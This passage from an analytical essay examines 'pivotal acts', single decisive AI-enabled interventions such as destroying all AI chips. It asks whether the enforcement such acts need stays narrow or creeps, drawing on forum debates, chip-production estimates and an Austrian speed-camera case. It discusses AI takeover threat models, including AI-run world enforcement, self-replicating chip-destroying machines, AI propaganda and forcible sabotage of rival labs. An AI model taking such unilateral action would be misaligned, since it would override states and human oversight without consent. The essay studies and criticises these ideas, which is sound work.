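# Pivotal acts and scope creep: whether one decisive intervention against an AI race can stay narrow

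## What a pivotal act is and how to tell whether control stays narrow

A pivotal act is one action by one actor, usually with the help of a powerful artificial intelligence (AI), that decisively improves humanity's chance of surviving AI. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI from harming people. The usual example is destroying every advanced AI chip in the world.

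Some people object to that example because nobody has authorised anyone to do it. A more practical worry is that manufacturers can build new chips, so the effect lasts only while somebody stops them, and stopping them may mean watching factories, then laboratories, then the people who work there. Supporters of pivotal acts tend to picture a short intervention with one target, while critics expect a permanent police force with a growing remit. Which side is right may well depend on the proposed act.

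### The race argument

Several groups are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and none of them controls the others. A single unsafe system might be a catastrophe for everyone. Yudkowsky thinks such a catastrophe is likely because alignment, making an AI pursue what its designers or users intend, is far beyond present techniques. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he says that he is not asking for perfection, and that the field is not on course to build even a powerful AI that almost certainly won't kill everyone.

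If both suppositions hold, one group's care protects the world only from that group. If five groups each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Making one of the five perfectly safe lowers it to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. These numbers are invented, and real groups copy each other's methods, so their mistakes would not be independent. Still, it's hard to find plausible numbers for which one careful group out of five is enough.

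*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky imagines a group that puts a weak, harmless AI to some admirable use. This doesn't prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. If the group stops only that laboratory, some open-source project destroys the world a year later. The careful group therefore has to carry out a pivotal act, either by stopping the other developers or by changing the situation so much that their systems no longer pose the same threat.

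The argument for a pivotal act depends on the premises that ordinary engineering won't be enough for alignment and that many well-behaved AIs couldn't contain one bad one. If either premise is false, a single unsafe system would be a serious accident, but the world would survive it. The argument also assumes that many modest improvements don't add up to safety, though they usually do. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with layers of defence at many points, and they need a heroic rescue when those layers have failed. Defenders of the concept answer that a rule of thumb about complex systems can't establish whether AGI is an exception. Critch himself wants a large change of course, but he objects to getting all of it from a single agent. He proposes instead a "pivotal process", in which many institutions reach the same kind of outcome through many separate steps.

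### A guarded term

In his 2015 entry *Pivotal act* on Arbital, a wiki he used to explain alignment, Yudkowsky defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". He calls the term "guarded", meaning that readers should not stretch it.

Yudkowsky wanted a word for events that decisively change the situation by themselves, so that nobody could pass off a small contribution to a large pool of good things as one of them. He was thinking of what happens when a funder worried about human extinction starts offering grants for AI safety. Researchers will be tempted to write papers they know they can finish, such as one on robotic cars and unemployment among truck drivers. If asked what this has to do with extinction, an applicant can say that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries are worse at avoiding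 an arms race. One can argue for each link, but by that standard nearly everything is relevant.

The entry explains the difference with a deck of cards. A few cards are aces, which stand for superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human in almost every field), and the rest are not. The dealer keeps dealing until a red ace or a black ace comes up, the good ending or the bad one. Here is how various other cards would count:

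- A card that raises the share of red among the remaining aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, although the game goes on.
- A joker that permanently prevents any ace from appearing is "astronomically significant", though not necessarily good.
- A card that makes the dealing 1% slower is neither.
- A card that moves the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable, and still not pivotal.

Until late 2021, "pivotal" covered disasters as well as rescues, so an AI wiping out humanity also counted as a pivotal event. Researchers kept needing a short term for the rescues alone, and Yudkowsky agreed to change the definitions. "Pivotal act" now refers only to the good kind of event, "existential catastrophe" refers to the bad kind, and "astronomically significant event" covers both.

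Two examples in the older version bear on how long control lasts. Preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences was listed as a pivotal event, with the remark that in the nice case the prevention would be temporary and the collateral damage acceptable. A unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies was only a borderline case. The early text thus already described good prevention as temporary, and it did not count permanent monitoring as a clear win.

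Few people read the entry. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complained in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022) that most people had picked up the term from context. He wrote that he had only begun to hear it in 2020 and that it spread when MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. The meaning people picked up was usually narrower and more violent than the entry's. Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) is about acts of the form "forcibly shut down all other A(G)I projects", which is probably what most people now take the phrase to mean.

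Some acts are pivotal in the common sense but not in the guarded one, and vice versa. If a group shuts down every rival and the rivals rebuild within three years, the group has only delayed the danger, unless someone has a plan to turn those three years into a lasting solution. An act can also be pivotal without forcing anybody to do anything. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI helps to scan fifty human researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, so that each can do some 27 years of thinking about alignment per calendar day. This doesn't require inspecting anyone's factories. The worry that control will spread applies to acts that work by prohibition, which are the ones people mostly argue about.

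Yudkowsky intended the term for acts that use powerful AI, according to *What are "pivotal acts"?*, an explainer from AISafety.info. The hope is that aligning an AI for one limited job is easier than aligning it for everything. MIRI's researchers gauge the power required with the "strawberry task". The AI must produce two strawberries identical at the cellular level and then cease all action. An AI might manage to stop like that, but people would still have to keep the act's effect in place.

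### Planned enforcement and unplanned growth

Lawyers and sociologists use the term "function creep" to mean, roughly, the expansion of a system or technology beyond its original purposes. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) found that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had written a paper on what it meant. Bert-Jaap Koops, a professor of regulation and technology at Tilburg University, defined it more precisely as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The word "imperceptibly" is important because technologies acquire new uses all the time, and much of that is innovation. According to an announcement of a Tilburg University seminar on the article, function creep causes concern because a qualitative change has taken place and people have not acknowledged that it needs discussing.

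Koops was writing about data systems, not measures such as a ban on AI chips. Scope creep is broader. It is the growth of any control beyond its originally stated target, methods, people or period, whether open or stealthy.

Critics of pivotal acts often confuse scope creep with follow-up enforcement, the continuing monitoring and force that an intervention needs for its effect to last. A ban on new chips won't work if nobody inspects the factories, so anyone who proposes the ban is also proposing inspectors, whether or not they say so. The need for inspectors may be a very good reason to reject the plan, but their arrival isn't scope creep if the plan needed them from the first day.

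In a comment on Critch's second essay, Yudkowsky asks his critics what violence awaits countries that refuse to let their computers be monitored, and who would control the drones. He says a process run by many institutions could be frightening too, and that it sounds milder mostly because its advocates have left it vague. His own proposals should meet the same standard. A proposal that names the dramatic act but omits the decades of inspection afterwards is also vague, and when the inspectors arrive, the public will reasonably feel that the terms have changed.

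Unplanned growth is different because the people who supported the first step did not need the second and might have voted against it. The law professor Eugene Volokh described how this can happen even if nobody changes their mind. His example, from a 2003 law review article reissued on his blog as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022), is a marijuana ban in a country where any change of policy needs 55% of the vote. A proposal to go straight from legal marijuana to a harshly enforced ban gets 50% and fails, but a lightly enforced ban gets 60% and passes. Once the mild ban is in force, harsh enforcement gains the 20% of voters who opposed any ban but dislike an openly flouted law even more. It loses another 10%, who supported the strict ban only as an alternative to no ban. Harsh enforcement now has 60% and passes. Repeal would get only 50%, so the country cannot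 undo a policy it would have rejected at the start.

Volokh says the percentages are stylised and claims only that the pattern is plausible. The example does show that an outcome nobody planned can still be foreseeable. He suggests that before the first vote, people should ask what enforcement problems the mild rule will create, what harsher rule will then look attractive, how bad and how likely that rule is, and whether some assurance given in advance could block it.

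Controls also grow because the first step makes the next one cheaper. In another instalment, Volokh imagines street cameras whose tapes are recycled daily and have no link to face-recognition software. Once the cameras are installed, keeping the recordings and adding the software costs far less than building the whole system from nothing. Controls can also grow because people remember a rule but forget the reason for it. For example, a city might install cameras that photograph only drivers who run red lights, and years later someone might cite them as proof that the government may record all conduct in public. In these cases, people extend the controls. *Reassembling surveillance creep*, by Bøge and Lauritsen, contrasts the common belief that surveillance spreads automatically with research that traces creep to inventive people who find new uses for the equipment.

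### Five questions and a speed camera

Judging whether a control has stayed narrow requires a record of what it was at the start. A usable record need only answer five questions: what does the rule forbid, whom do the enforcers watch, by what means, for how long, and who decides? Answering the same questions some years later shows which answers have changed. If the plan needed a change all along, that change is planned enforcement rather than creep.

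Austria's Section Control system is a small, well-documented example of control with legal limits. Cameras record cars along a stretch of road, and a computer works out their average speed. After the authorities fined a driver whom the system had caught in a Vienna tunnel, the Constitutional Court examined the law behind it and, in its judgment of 15 June 2007, upheld it on conditions. The court's press notice, *Einsatz der Section Control nur unter bestimmten Bedingungen zulässig* ("Use of Section Control permissible only under certain conditions"), lists them. The operators had to delete at once all data that did not show a speeding offence. Each monitored stretch had to have exact limits and a particular danger that justified the cameras. The transport minister had to designate each stretch by published regulation, so that drivers could know about the control in advance and contest it.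 The tunnel had no such regulation, and the court held that its cameras could not lawfully gather data until it did.

In 2018 the government proposed giving the police the data. The Austrian Ministry of Justice (2018) objected through its constitutional service, which noted that the bill covered all the data, unfiltered. It also asked why the wider purposes and the two-week storage period were necessary, given what the court had said in 2007. Parliament still passed the law that year.

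| Question | After the 2007 ruling | Under the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| What does the rule forbid? | Speeding on one defined stretch | Speeding there, but the data also serve police searches and criminal justice in general |
| Whom do the enforcers watch? | Speeders; everyone else's data vanish at once | Every driver who passes |
| By what means? | Cameras that measure average speed | The same cameras, plus comparison with police records |
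| For how long? | No storage of data on drivers who kept to the limit | Up to two weeks |
| Who decides? | The transport minister, by a regulation that drivers can contest | The police, who obtain the data on request |

All five answers changed, though the cameras did not have to. Enforcing a speed limit did not require the extra powers, so they expanded the original plan and were not a hidden part of it. This counts as scope creep, but not as function creep in Koops's strict sense, because Parliament made the change openly, in a statute, after public warnings.

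It was also reversible. Members of both chambers of parliament challenged the provision, and the Austrian Constitutional Court (2019) struck it down on 11 December 2019. The court held that the transfer affected people whether or not they had done anything to prompt it, and that nothing in the law limited police use of the data to serious crimes. The speed cameras stayed, since the operative text in the court's press release, *Kfz-Kennzeichenerfassung und „Bundestrojaner“ verfassungswidrig* (2019), annuls only the sentence of the road traffic act on handing data to the police.

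### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that a pivotal act ends the danger, after which control can stop. This would be true if the act led to a lasting solution, for instance because it gave researchers enough time to solve alignment and everyone then adopted the result.

The rival hypothesis is that the danger returns unless control continues and widens. People would still know how to rebuild destroyed equipment. Algorithmic progress, the discovery of better methods, would also let them reach the same AI capability with less compute (computing work). Suppose such methods halve the compute required every year. A ban that covers every dangerous project today would, in three years, have to cover projects using an eighth as much compute. That means more machines, more owners and more inspections, even if the inspectors never want new powers. This widening is foreseeable, so an honest plan would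 include it from the outset. The growth that Volokh describes would add to it.

A control can also continue without widening. Austria still measures speed on its motorways and may do so indefinitely, with the police denied access to the data. A control on AI chips might likewise become permanent and stay narrow, an outcome between the clean ending some people hoped for and the police state others predicted. In Austria, that outcome depended on legislators who could sue and a court that could rule against the government. A pivotal act, as the term is commonly used, is the work of one actor who has just overpowered everyone else, so for each proposal the fifth question, who decides, needs an answer that still holds after the act.

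## Destroying all advanced AI chips

Yudkowsky's shorthand for destroying the world's AI chips is "burn all GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, do many simple calculations at once, which makes them well suited to training AI. Much of the argument about pivotal acts has centered on this example, although Yudkowsky says nobody would carry it out in real life. It is also easy to test, because good estimates exist of how fast manufacturers could replace the chips.

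### The argument, premise by premise

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky arrives at the act by ruling out easier ways to survive. The premises run roughly as follows:

1. AGI will not stop at the human level. AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, overtook everything people knew about the game after a day or so.
2. A capable enough system could overpower humanity from a modest starting point, such as an internet connection. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one, so they have to get alignment right on the "first critical try".
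3. Powerful developers who all agree to hold back only delay the danger. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so two years after the leader could destroy the world, five other groups could do it too.
4. A weak and harmless AI doesn't stop anybody else. If harmlessness were all that mattered, Yudkowsky remarks, a sponge would do.
5. One of the first groups to have AGI must therefore carry out a pivotal act with it.
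6. No such act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work.

The boldest of these claims is that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning tasks that would stop the race and that an AI could do while too weak to be dangerous. If such a task existed, people could do it now without the AI. They can't, because the rivals they would have to stop are about as capable as they are and would resist. Winning takes a system that can think of things its owners can't, and weakness no longer makes such a system safe. Its owners can't practise either, since people would notice the first failed attempt at burning all the GPUs. They also can't teach it only the useful half of a skill, since, as Yudkowsky says, an AI that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

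This argument is persuasive about GPUs but less so about every possible pivotal act. AlphaZero plays Go far better than any person and threatens nobody, because a Go board is a closed world. A pivotal task that was closed in the same way might be safe without being weak. Searching the whole Earth for chips is not closed, and nobody has named a pivotal task that is. Yudkowsky sees no reason why one should exist. Part of his evidence is a failed search for one, which supports his view but doesn't prove it.

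The premise about developers holding back matters more for the scope of control. Yudkowsky allows one exception to it. Restraint would lift the time limit if progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He applies this demanding standard to voluntary agreements, but it applies equally to burning chips, which stops neither the factories nor the people who write the algorithms. By his reasoning, burning the GPUs and doing nothing else is also only a delay.

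### What the example is for

Yudkowsky uses "melt all GPUs" as his example of a pivotal act because it is unrealistic. He expects every workable act to lie outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people will discuss without outrage, so he picked one that he could honestly disown. If somebody is appalled, he can explain why nobody would do it. Microscopic machines would have to move through the open air, find the chips, and leave people and vital infrastructure alone. Aligning an AI that could manage this would be much harder than aligning one for the easiest pivotal act he can see. He uses the example only to indicate how powerful an AI would need to be, and describes it as a mild overestimate of what a real act would take.

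The objection that tiny chip-eating machines are far-fetched therefore doesn't apply to his argument. But he doesn't say what the easiest act is, and when a questioner asked how he meant to pass it on to the people who might need it, nothing public came of the question. Because nobody has described the plan, critics can't ask who would do the monitoring or for how long.

Melting the chips may be a poor measure of how hard a pivotal act would be. The example is meant as an overestimate, so it should be harder than the act Yudkowsky needs. If manufacturers can replace the melted chips within a year, then melting them is easier than that act, and the example underestimates the difficulty.

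He seems to accept this. In a forum comment he wrote that the act counts as pivotal if the machines melt the GPU farms and also prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. That would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock", whereas melting alone would cause a short and costly delay. He also said that the difficulty of a pivotal act includes whatever it takes to keep things from collapsing immediately afterwards. So the version he defends includes follow-up enforcement from the start, unlike the popular version, in which a laboratory melts the chips and the race is over.

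### Rebuilding the stock

Suppose that every AI chip in the world disappears tonight and the factories survive. Let the lost stock be S, and suppose that it had been growing g-fold a year. Without the act, the stock after t years would have been S × gᵗ, which means that the factories would have added S × (gᵗ − 1). After the act, those additions are all there is. They make up for the loss when gᵗ − 1 = 1, so gᵗ = 2 and

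t = ln 2 / ln g.

This is simply the time in which the stock would have doubled.

According to *AI chips*, a collection of estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since then, though they aren't statistically significant. It puts the growth of Nvidia's chips alone at 2.3 times a year since 2019, and a January 2026 estimate for all the major designers is 3.3 times a year since 2022. The most recent figure for total capacity, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, is 2.6 times in a year.

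| What is growing | Growth per year | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chips since 2019 | 2.3× | 10 months |
| Computing power sold per quarter since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Total capacity in the latest year | 2.6× | Just under 9 months |
| All major designers' chips since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months |

The figure of 2.5 is for sales, while the formula is about the stock. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. If it was 1 at the start of that year, it was 3 at the end, so manufacturers added 2. If they sell 2.5 times as much in 2026, they add 5, and the stock reaches 8. At the same growth they would make 12.5 in 2027 and replace the 8 in just under nine months, which agrees with the formula.

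Destroying the chips would delay a catastrophic project by at most nine months, whatever level of computing power is dangerous. Suppose such a project becomes possible when the world's stock of chips is L times what it was on the day of the act. If L is 1, the delay is nine months. If the threshold is higher, the delay is ln(1 + 1/L) / ln g years, where g is the factor by which the stock grows each year. For a tenfold threshold that is a little over five weeks, because by then the destroyed chips would have been a small part of the total. If the threshold is lower, the factories would rebuild the stock to that level sooner, and for a threshold of one tenth the delay is again about five weeks. After three years the world would have 94% of the chips it would have had without the act.

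Yudkowsky says that burning the GPUs would stop a rival from destroying the world six months later, and on these numbers he could be right. But he also describes the purpose as preventing the world's destruction in six months or three years, and melting the GPUs would do almost nothing by itself to prevent it over three years.

The delay could be longer than nine months if investors refused to pay for chips that could melt again, because factories would then make fewer. It could be shorter if frightened governments ordered emergency production, though they would find more spare capacity for logic chips than for memory or packaging. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of the world's output of advanced logic chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins the parts together. Incomplete destruction would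 also shorten the delay. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. Destroying all of their chips and nobody else's would cause a delay of about seven months.

Better algorithms would also shorten the delay. If they halve the compute needed for a given result every year, the new chips would match the ability of the old stock after just under seven months. This assumes that algorithms keep improving at that rate, but progress would probably slow because researchers would have no chips for experiments in the first weeks and very few after that.

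### From chips to factories, tools and people

A group that wants more than nine months has to deal with the factories. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides AI chip production into design, fabrication and packaging. Other firms then usually build the chips into servers and the servers into racks.

Few companies can do the hardest parts of making advanced AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, according to Epoch AI. The other main choke points are high-bandwidth memory, made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and the lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns, made by the Dutch firm ASML. The argument that enforcement can stay narrow starts from this concentration, because inspectors would need to watch perhaps a dozen companies and billions of people would never meet an inspector.

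The damage would depend heavily on which factories they closed, though. If AI chips take 12% of advanced logic output, destroying those production lines also destroys the other 88%, which goes into products that nobody wanted to ban. A ban on AI memory and packaging would do much less damage, since AI already uses nearly all of that output. But the ban would work only as long as inspectors could tell an AI chip's packaging from other packaging, and manufacturers who lost one method would look for another.

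Closing chip factories isn't enough, because ASML can equip new ones. If the enforcers also control the machines, engineers who know how the machines work can try to build their own. That would be slow, perhaps taking many years, so the enforcers' job gets easier as they move down the chain. It also gets more intrusive, because they end up watching people for what they know. Stopping software progress would mean watching people who can do their work with only a whiteboard.

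| Question | Melting the chips once | Keeping them gone |
|---|---|---|
| What does the rule forbid? | Having an advanced AI chip on the day | Making one, or the memory, packaging and machines for one, and linking many weaker chips |
| Whom do the enforcers watch? | Owners of data centres and other stocks of chips | Also chipmakers, toolmakers and the engineers who could start again |
| By what means? | One wave of destruction | Inspection, with more destruction when inspection fails |
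| For how long? | Days | Until someone solves alignment or ends the ban |
| Who decides? | The group that has the AI | The same group, or a government that takes the AI from it |

Everything in the right-hand column is follow-up enforcement. Anyone who endorsed a lasting end to the race has, in effect, endorsed that enforcement too, but someone who endorsed only the left-hand column has not. Real scope creep would begin with a target that has nothing to do with AI. Yudkowsky concedes that if an AI could safely send out machines to find and melt all GPU farms, it would probably not be much harder to have them melt other things, or to show convincingly that they could. The next step would then take almost no extra effort, whereas in Volokh's street camera example it only becomes cheaper.

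### "An AGI-powered world government"

In April 2022, a commenter on Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* asked what was supposed to happen after the GPUs had melted. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who defends the concept of pivotal acts, conceded that melting them would not be a pivotal act alone, since there would have to be some way to prevent new ones. He didn't think this required military force. He suggested that an AGI might persuade people with propaganda, or make tiny machines that kept destroying GPUs and did little else, but he offered these examples only to show how varied the possibilities were.

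The reader replied that this was the point. Any real pivotal act would "essentially require the AI team to become an AGI-powered world government", and an AI that could persuade the whole world to comply was another version of that. If the plan were workable, the reader argued, there should be at least one example that looked good in detail, but nobody had produced one. MIRI might have a secret plan, but an outsider also had to consider the possibility of self-delusion. Another participant thought problems like this were why Yudkowsky had become so pessimistic, because worldwide cooperation looked hopeless and no weak act could replace it.

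The argument establishes only that the team would need to overrule every state on one subject. "World government" is too broad a term for this, since the team could leave taxes, schools and borders alone. But it would have to use force against states that resisted, and no higher body could tell it to stop. Whether it kept to its one subject would depend on its own restraint.

One supporter in the discussion of melting GPUs answered the practical half of the objection. They agreed that the group might have to act again to preserve the result, but argued that a group in this position would be able to. That is probably true, but it means that enforcement is feasible only if the group stays overwhelmingly powerful for as long as the ban lasts.

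It is also unclear whether the group would stay in charge. A questioner argued to Yudkowsky that the nearest authorities would arrest the team as soon as it acted and use the AGI for other purposes. Yudkowsky had no realistic story of how a team would get to that point, but he found it easier to imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, forming a secret team or making an emergency pact with Singapore than to imagine anyone aligning the AI. The questioner doubted that a small state would be enough, because larger ones would be very tempted to seize the AGI and Singapore would be under enormous pressure for having helped to destroy other people's property. Someone else replied that countries would hesitate to threaten an ally of a power that could find and melt any object it chose.

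Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so a laboratory in California that burned the world's chips would mostly be destroying property in its own country. Critch argues in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that the trouble starts before the attack, because a laboratory that intends to burn everyone's GPUs will frighten the others.

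### Machines that never stop

Of Wentworth's suggestions, the self-sustaining machines come closest to a control whose scope cannot grow. They would spread everywhere, resist attempts to wipe them out, destroy GPUs and otherwise do nothing. They would operate without inspectors or a new government, so nobody could widen the rule later.

A commenter on Critch's essay called the idea of machines that destroy GPUs cute and expected people to get around the machines' definition of "GPU". The definition is a problem because the word, taken literally, leaves out TPUs, which Google designed for AI, and Amazon's Trainium chips. The two companies account for much of the AI compute that Nvidia doesn't supply. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped computing power equal to about 2 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses as its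 unit. The literal word also covers the GPUs in every gaming computer. Epoch AI leaves gaming GPUs and Nvidia's self-driving car chips out of its count because it is interested in data centres, but a swarm of machines would need some way to tell by looking which chips to destroy.

Defining advanced chips by performance avoids having to list products. Epoch AI measures chips in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. But Epoch AI warns that paper specifications are an imperfect guide to real performance. Any fixed limit also encourages manufacturers to make chips that fall just below it. In the discussion with Yudkowsky, one sceptic asked whether the plan was to destroy every computer above 10¹⁵ operations per second, "except humans, of course", since a brain may do a comparable amount.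 The sceptic also asked about projects that spread their work over many small machines, as SETI@home did by using volunteers' home computers to search for extraterrestrial signals.

Another participant pointed out that CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, can do much of the same work. This person recalled a paper in which a cluster of CPUs had kept up with the GPUs of its day, and noted that everyone who wrote it worked for Intel, which sells CPUs. Chip designers would also work out which features the machines looked for and design an AI chip without them. To withstand such countermoves, the machines might have to destroy many more kinds of chips from the outset. The participant described this tradeoff as a curve, on which destroying more computers delays AGI for longer but also causes more disruption to an economy that uses them to run its supply chains.

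Yudkowsky's limit of one networked GPU is near the strict end of that curve. Read literally, it bans two gaming computers in the same house. If a dangerous project takes 100,000 GPUs today, and better algorithms halve the requirement every year, the project fits on one GPU after about 17 years, which, unlike nine months, is a substantial amount of time for alignment research. The starting figure is invented, and the limit might hold for much longer, since researchers who could never use more than one GPU would surely make slower progress.

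After that, the fixed rule fails. Somebody could prevent this by letting the machines receive new definitions, but then whoever sends the definitions would decide what the whole world may build. Yudkowsky's "unlock" has the same drawback, since somebody has to hold the key and could abuse it. A swarm without a key would avoid that problem, but people couldn't end the ban once it had served its purpose, or correct the machines if they misidentified pacemakers as GPUs.

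### Uploading researchers instead

The rival proposal, an example from Arbital, is to scan researchers and run them as software, which would destroy nothing. These emulations would be computer models detailed enough to think as the scanned people do. Arbital has them running at 10,000 times normal speed, so a group with a six-month lead over its rivals would get 5,000 years of thought from each researcher. A commenter on Critch's essay had heard a figure of 1,000 years of thinking by uploaded people, which would take about five weeks at that speed.

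The proposal is appealing because, on these numbers, uploads might finish before anyone else caught up, so there would be nothing to enforce. A group relying on ordinary researchers would have to hold back the rest of the world for decades. But uploads need fast computers, so a group that also melted the world's chips would have to spare the ones running its uploads and forbid everyone else from having any.

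The standard objection is that by the time uploading works, somebody will already have a self-improving AI that is better than people, because engineers who can run a human mind on a computer can also run something at least as capable. Supporters replied that a limited AI could design a machine for scanning living tissue. Its owners would test the scanner on tissue other than brains, then on increasingly complex animals, and later use it to upload people without the AI. Another limited AI could design a factory for the very fast computers. The participant who suggested the factory also called the scenario "kind of silly" and thought that getting a limited AI to do good neuroscience was the larger obstacle. Even the person who had described the scanner suspected that it would come too late. Nobody in the exchange estimated how long any of these steps would take, although the whole proposal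 depends on the timing.

Some versions include ongoing enforcement. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in a comment on Critch's second essay, said he would like to run thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers. This might make it realistic to "keep tabs on the world's AGI progress" and to intervene locally before anything dangerous happened, without mass destruction of property. This is more surgical than melting GPUs, as Bensinger intended, but it requires more surveillance. A machine that hunts chips has to recognise hardware, while uploads who intervene only against dangerous projects have to know what each project is doing and judge how far it has got. They would need to monitor every laboratory in the world, including those that had done nothing wrong. One reader found this much more reasonable than burning GPUs but still couldn't see how the uploads would uncover every AGI project in time.

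Another supporter of uploading had in mind a version without interference. The uploads would build an AI to carry out what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer, and this AI would persuade the world to step back by honest argument. The uploads would have to stop anyone who was about to destroy the world in the meantime. The supporter hoped a big enough lead would make that unnecessary, but admitted this was a lot to ask. The supporter no longer thinks alignment is tractable enough for any of this and would rather halt AI and work on making people smarter. MIRI now argues for an international treaty.

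### Pressure inside the winning group

Uploading would give researchers thousands of years to work, but they might not use them. The forum essay *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* describes how this could happen even in a scenario with nearly everything supporters could want. A project enhances its members' intelligence in stages, trying each new method on only a quarter of them. The members build a limited AI that uploads them, permanently removes the threat from all rival projects, and keeps everyone calm and sane. A majority can vote to take away a member's vote or to launch a "sovereign" AI, one that acts in the world by itself.

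The group plans to keep improving and to take its time studying every proposal for the sovereign AI. Then the newest members, who are also the most capable, realise that their enhancement has changed their values. If the others find out, these members will lose their votes. If the programme continues, people with different values will take over the decisions anyway. Their best chance of shaping the sovereign AI is to launch one now, using an older proposal with no known faults. They are likely to be good at persuading the others, because it's hard to select people who can explain new ideas without also selecting for persuasiveness. They can even argue truthfully that waiting is dangerous, because the next generation might have alien values and hide them.

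The danger is that the proposal has a fault nobody has found. The essay gives the example of a published scheme for an AI that acts on humanity's combined wishes. The scheme turned out to give extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and the flaw went unnoticed for years. People who can build such an AI are not necessarily good at spotting what is wrong with its goal, just as putting a man on the moon takes a different skill from predicting what the moon programme will do to society.

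Wentworth objected that an act must buy ample time to count as pivotal. Another commenter, Martin Randall, replied that uploading a team of researchers counts as a pivotal act in Arbital's own text. The author removed "pivotal act" from the title but kept the argument. In a later scenario, the United Nations Security Council authorises the limited AI and a worldwide electorate chooses the sovereign AI's goal, but the rush still happens.

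This is weak evidence. The scenario is invented, and the essay acknowledges that every added detail makes it less likely. It is enough to refute the claim that stopping the rivals guarantees time, but it doesn't show how likely such a path is. A rule might also block the path. For example, the limited AI could refuse to launch anything for the first thousand years.

A simpler case in the essay is harder to dismiss because it involves no uploads or secrets. An ordinary population controls the limited AI and can launch a sovereign one with a two-thirds vote. One side has two thirds today, but a minority with other values grows a little each year. The majority sees that it will soon lose its chance, so it votes to launch. Governments that expect to lose the next election behave in much the same way, and this can happen without anyone being wicked or deceived. A waiting period would help only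 if somebody imposed it on the majority and the majority couldn't repeal it.

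## Critch's alternative: the same outcome through many institutions

Critch shares much of Yudkowsky's fear. In the first of his two essays, from April 2022, he accepts the race argument except for its last step, that the first group with a safe AGI should use it to disable everyone else. In the second, from June, he describes the pivotal process he would prefer. Such a process would better answer the question of who decides, but it's less obvious that it would forbid less, watch fewer people or end sooner.

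### What the intention does to a laboratory

Critch discusses plans to shut down rival projects "forcibly", by which he means in any way that breaks, or threatens to break, the norms of private property and public communication. His examples are hacking rivals and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, turning the law against them with machine-written media campaigns, and demonstrating a frightening power so that they shut down "or else". By this definition, the propaganda that Wentworth suggested as a way to avoid military force would still be forcible.

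He asks readers to picture an organisation that prepares for this over several years. It has to hire people who can tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world, and they will have trouble cooperating with neighbouring institutions. As the organisation grows and people come and go, the feeling of "us against the world" weakens. New recruits with ordinary opinions begin to look like outsiders, and colleagues suspect each other of losing commitment to the plan. If the organisation gets a powerful AI, its members will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them, which is a bad frame of mind for judging whether the AI is safe. Meanwhile, departing staff tell other companies about the plan. Employees there may fear for their own safety, since an attack on hardware can go wrong, so they hurry too.

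All of this is prediction. Critch names no organisation that had pursued a pivotal act, and he remarks with relief that the successful AI companies didn't seem to hold such views. One commenter answered that the incentives to race were already so strong that plans for pivotal acts would hardly add to them. The commenter was right about the incentives. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement signed in July 2026 by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. Ordinary competition was enough to produce that pressure, so the race of 2026 is no evidence for Critch's mechanism, though the mechanism could still make a race worse.

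Another commenter argued that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that a decent person who happens to gain the ability should use it. If every well-meaning developer followed this norm, each would be content for any of the others to gain the ability first, so they would have no reason to race each other. But they would have to agree on who is well-meaning, and a rival couldn't tell whether a company that endorsed the norm was waiting for the opportunity or working towards it.

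### Who should hold the off switch

Critch argues that even if AGI is dangerous and somebody has to stop the unsafe projects, it doesn't follow that the first company with an AGI should do it. The usual argument locates the danger in what "the group allows", and he would change this to what "the world allows". He expects a company to develop other surprising abilities long before it has AGI. It can show these to neutral, influential outsiders who had thought them impossible, and the outsiders can then help to regulate the technology.

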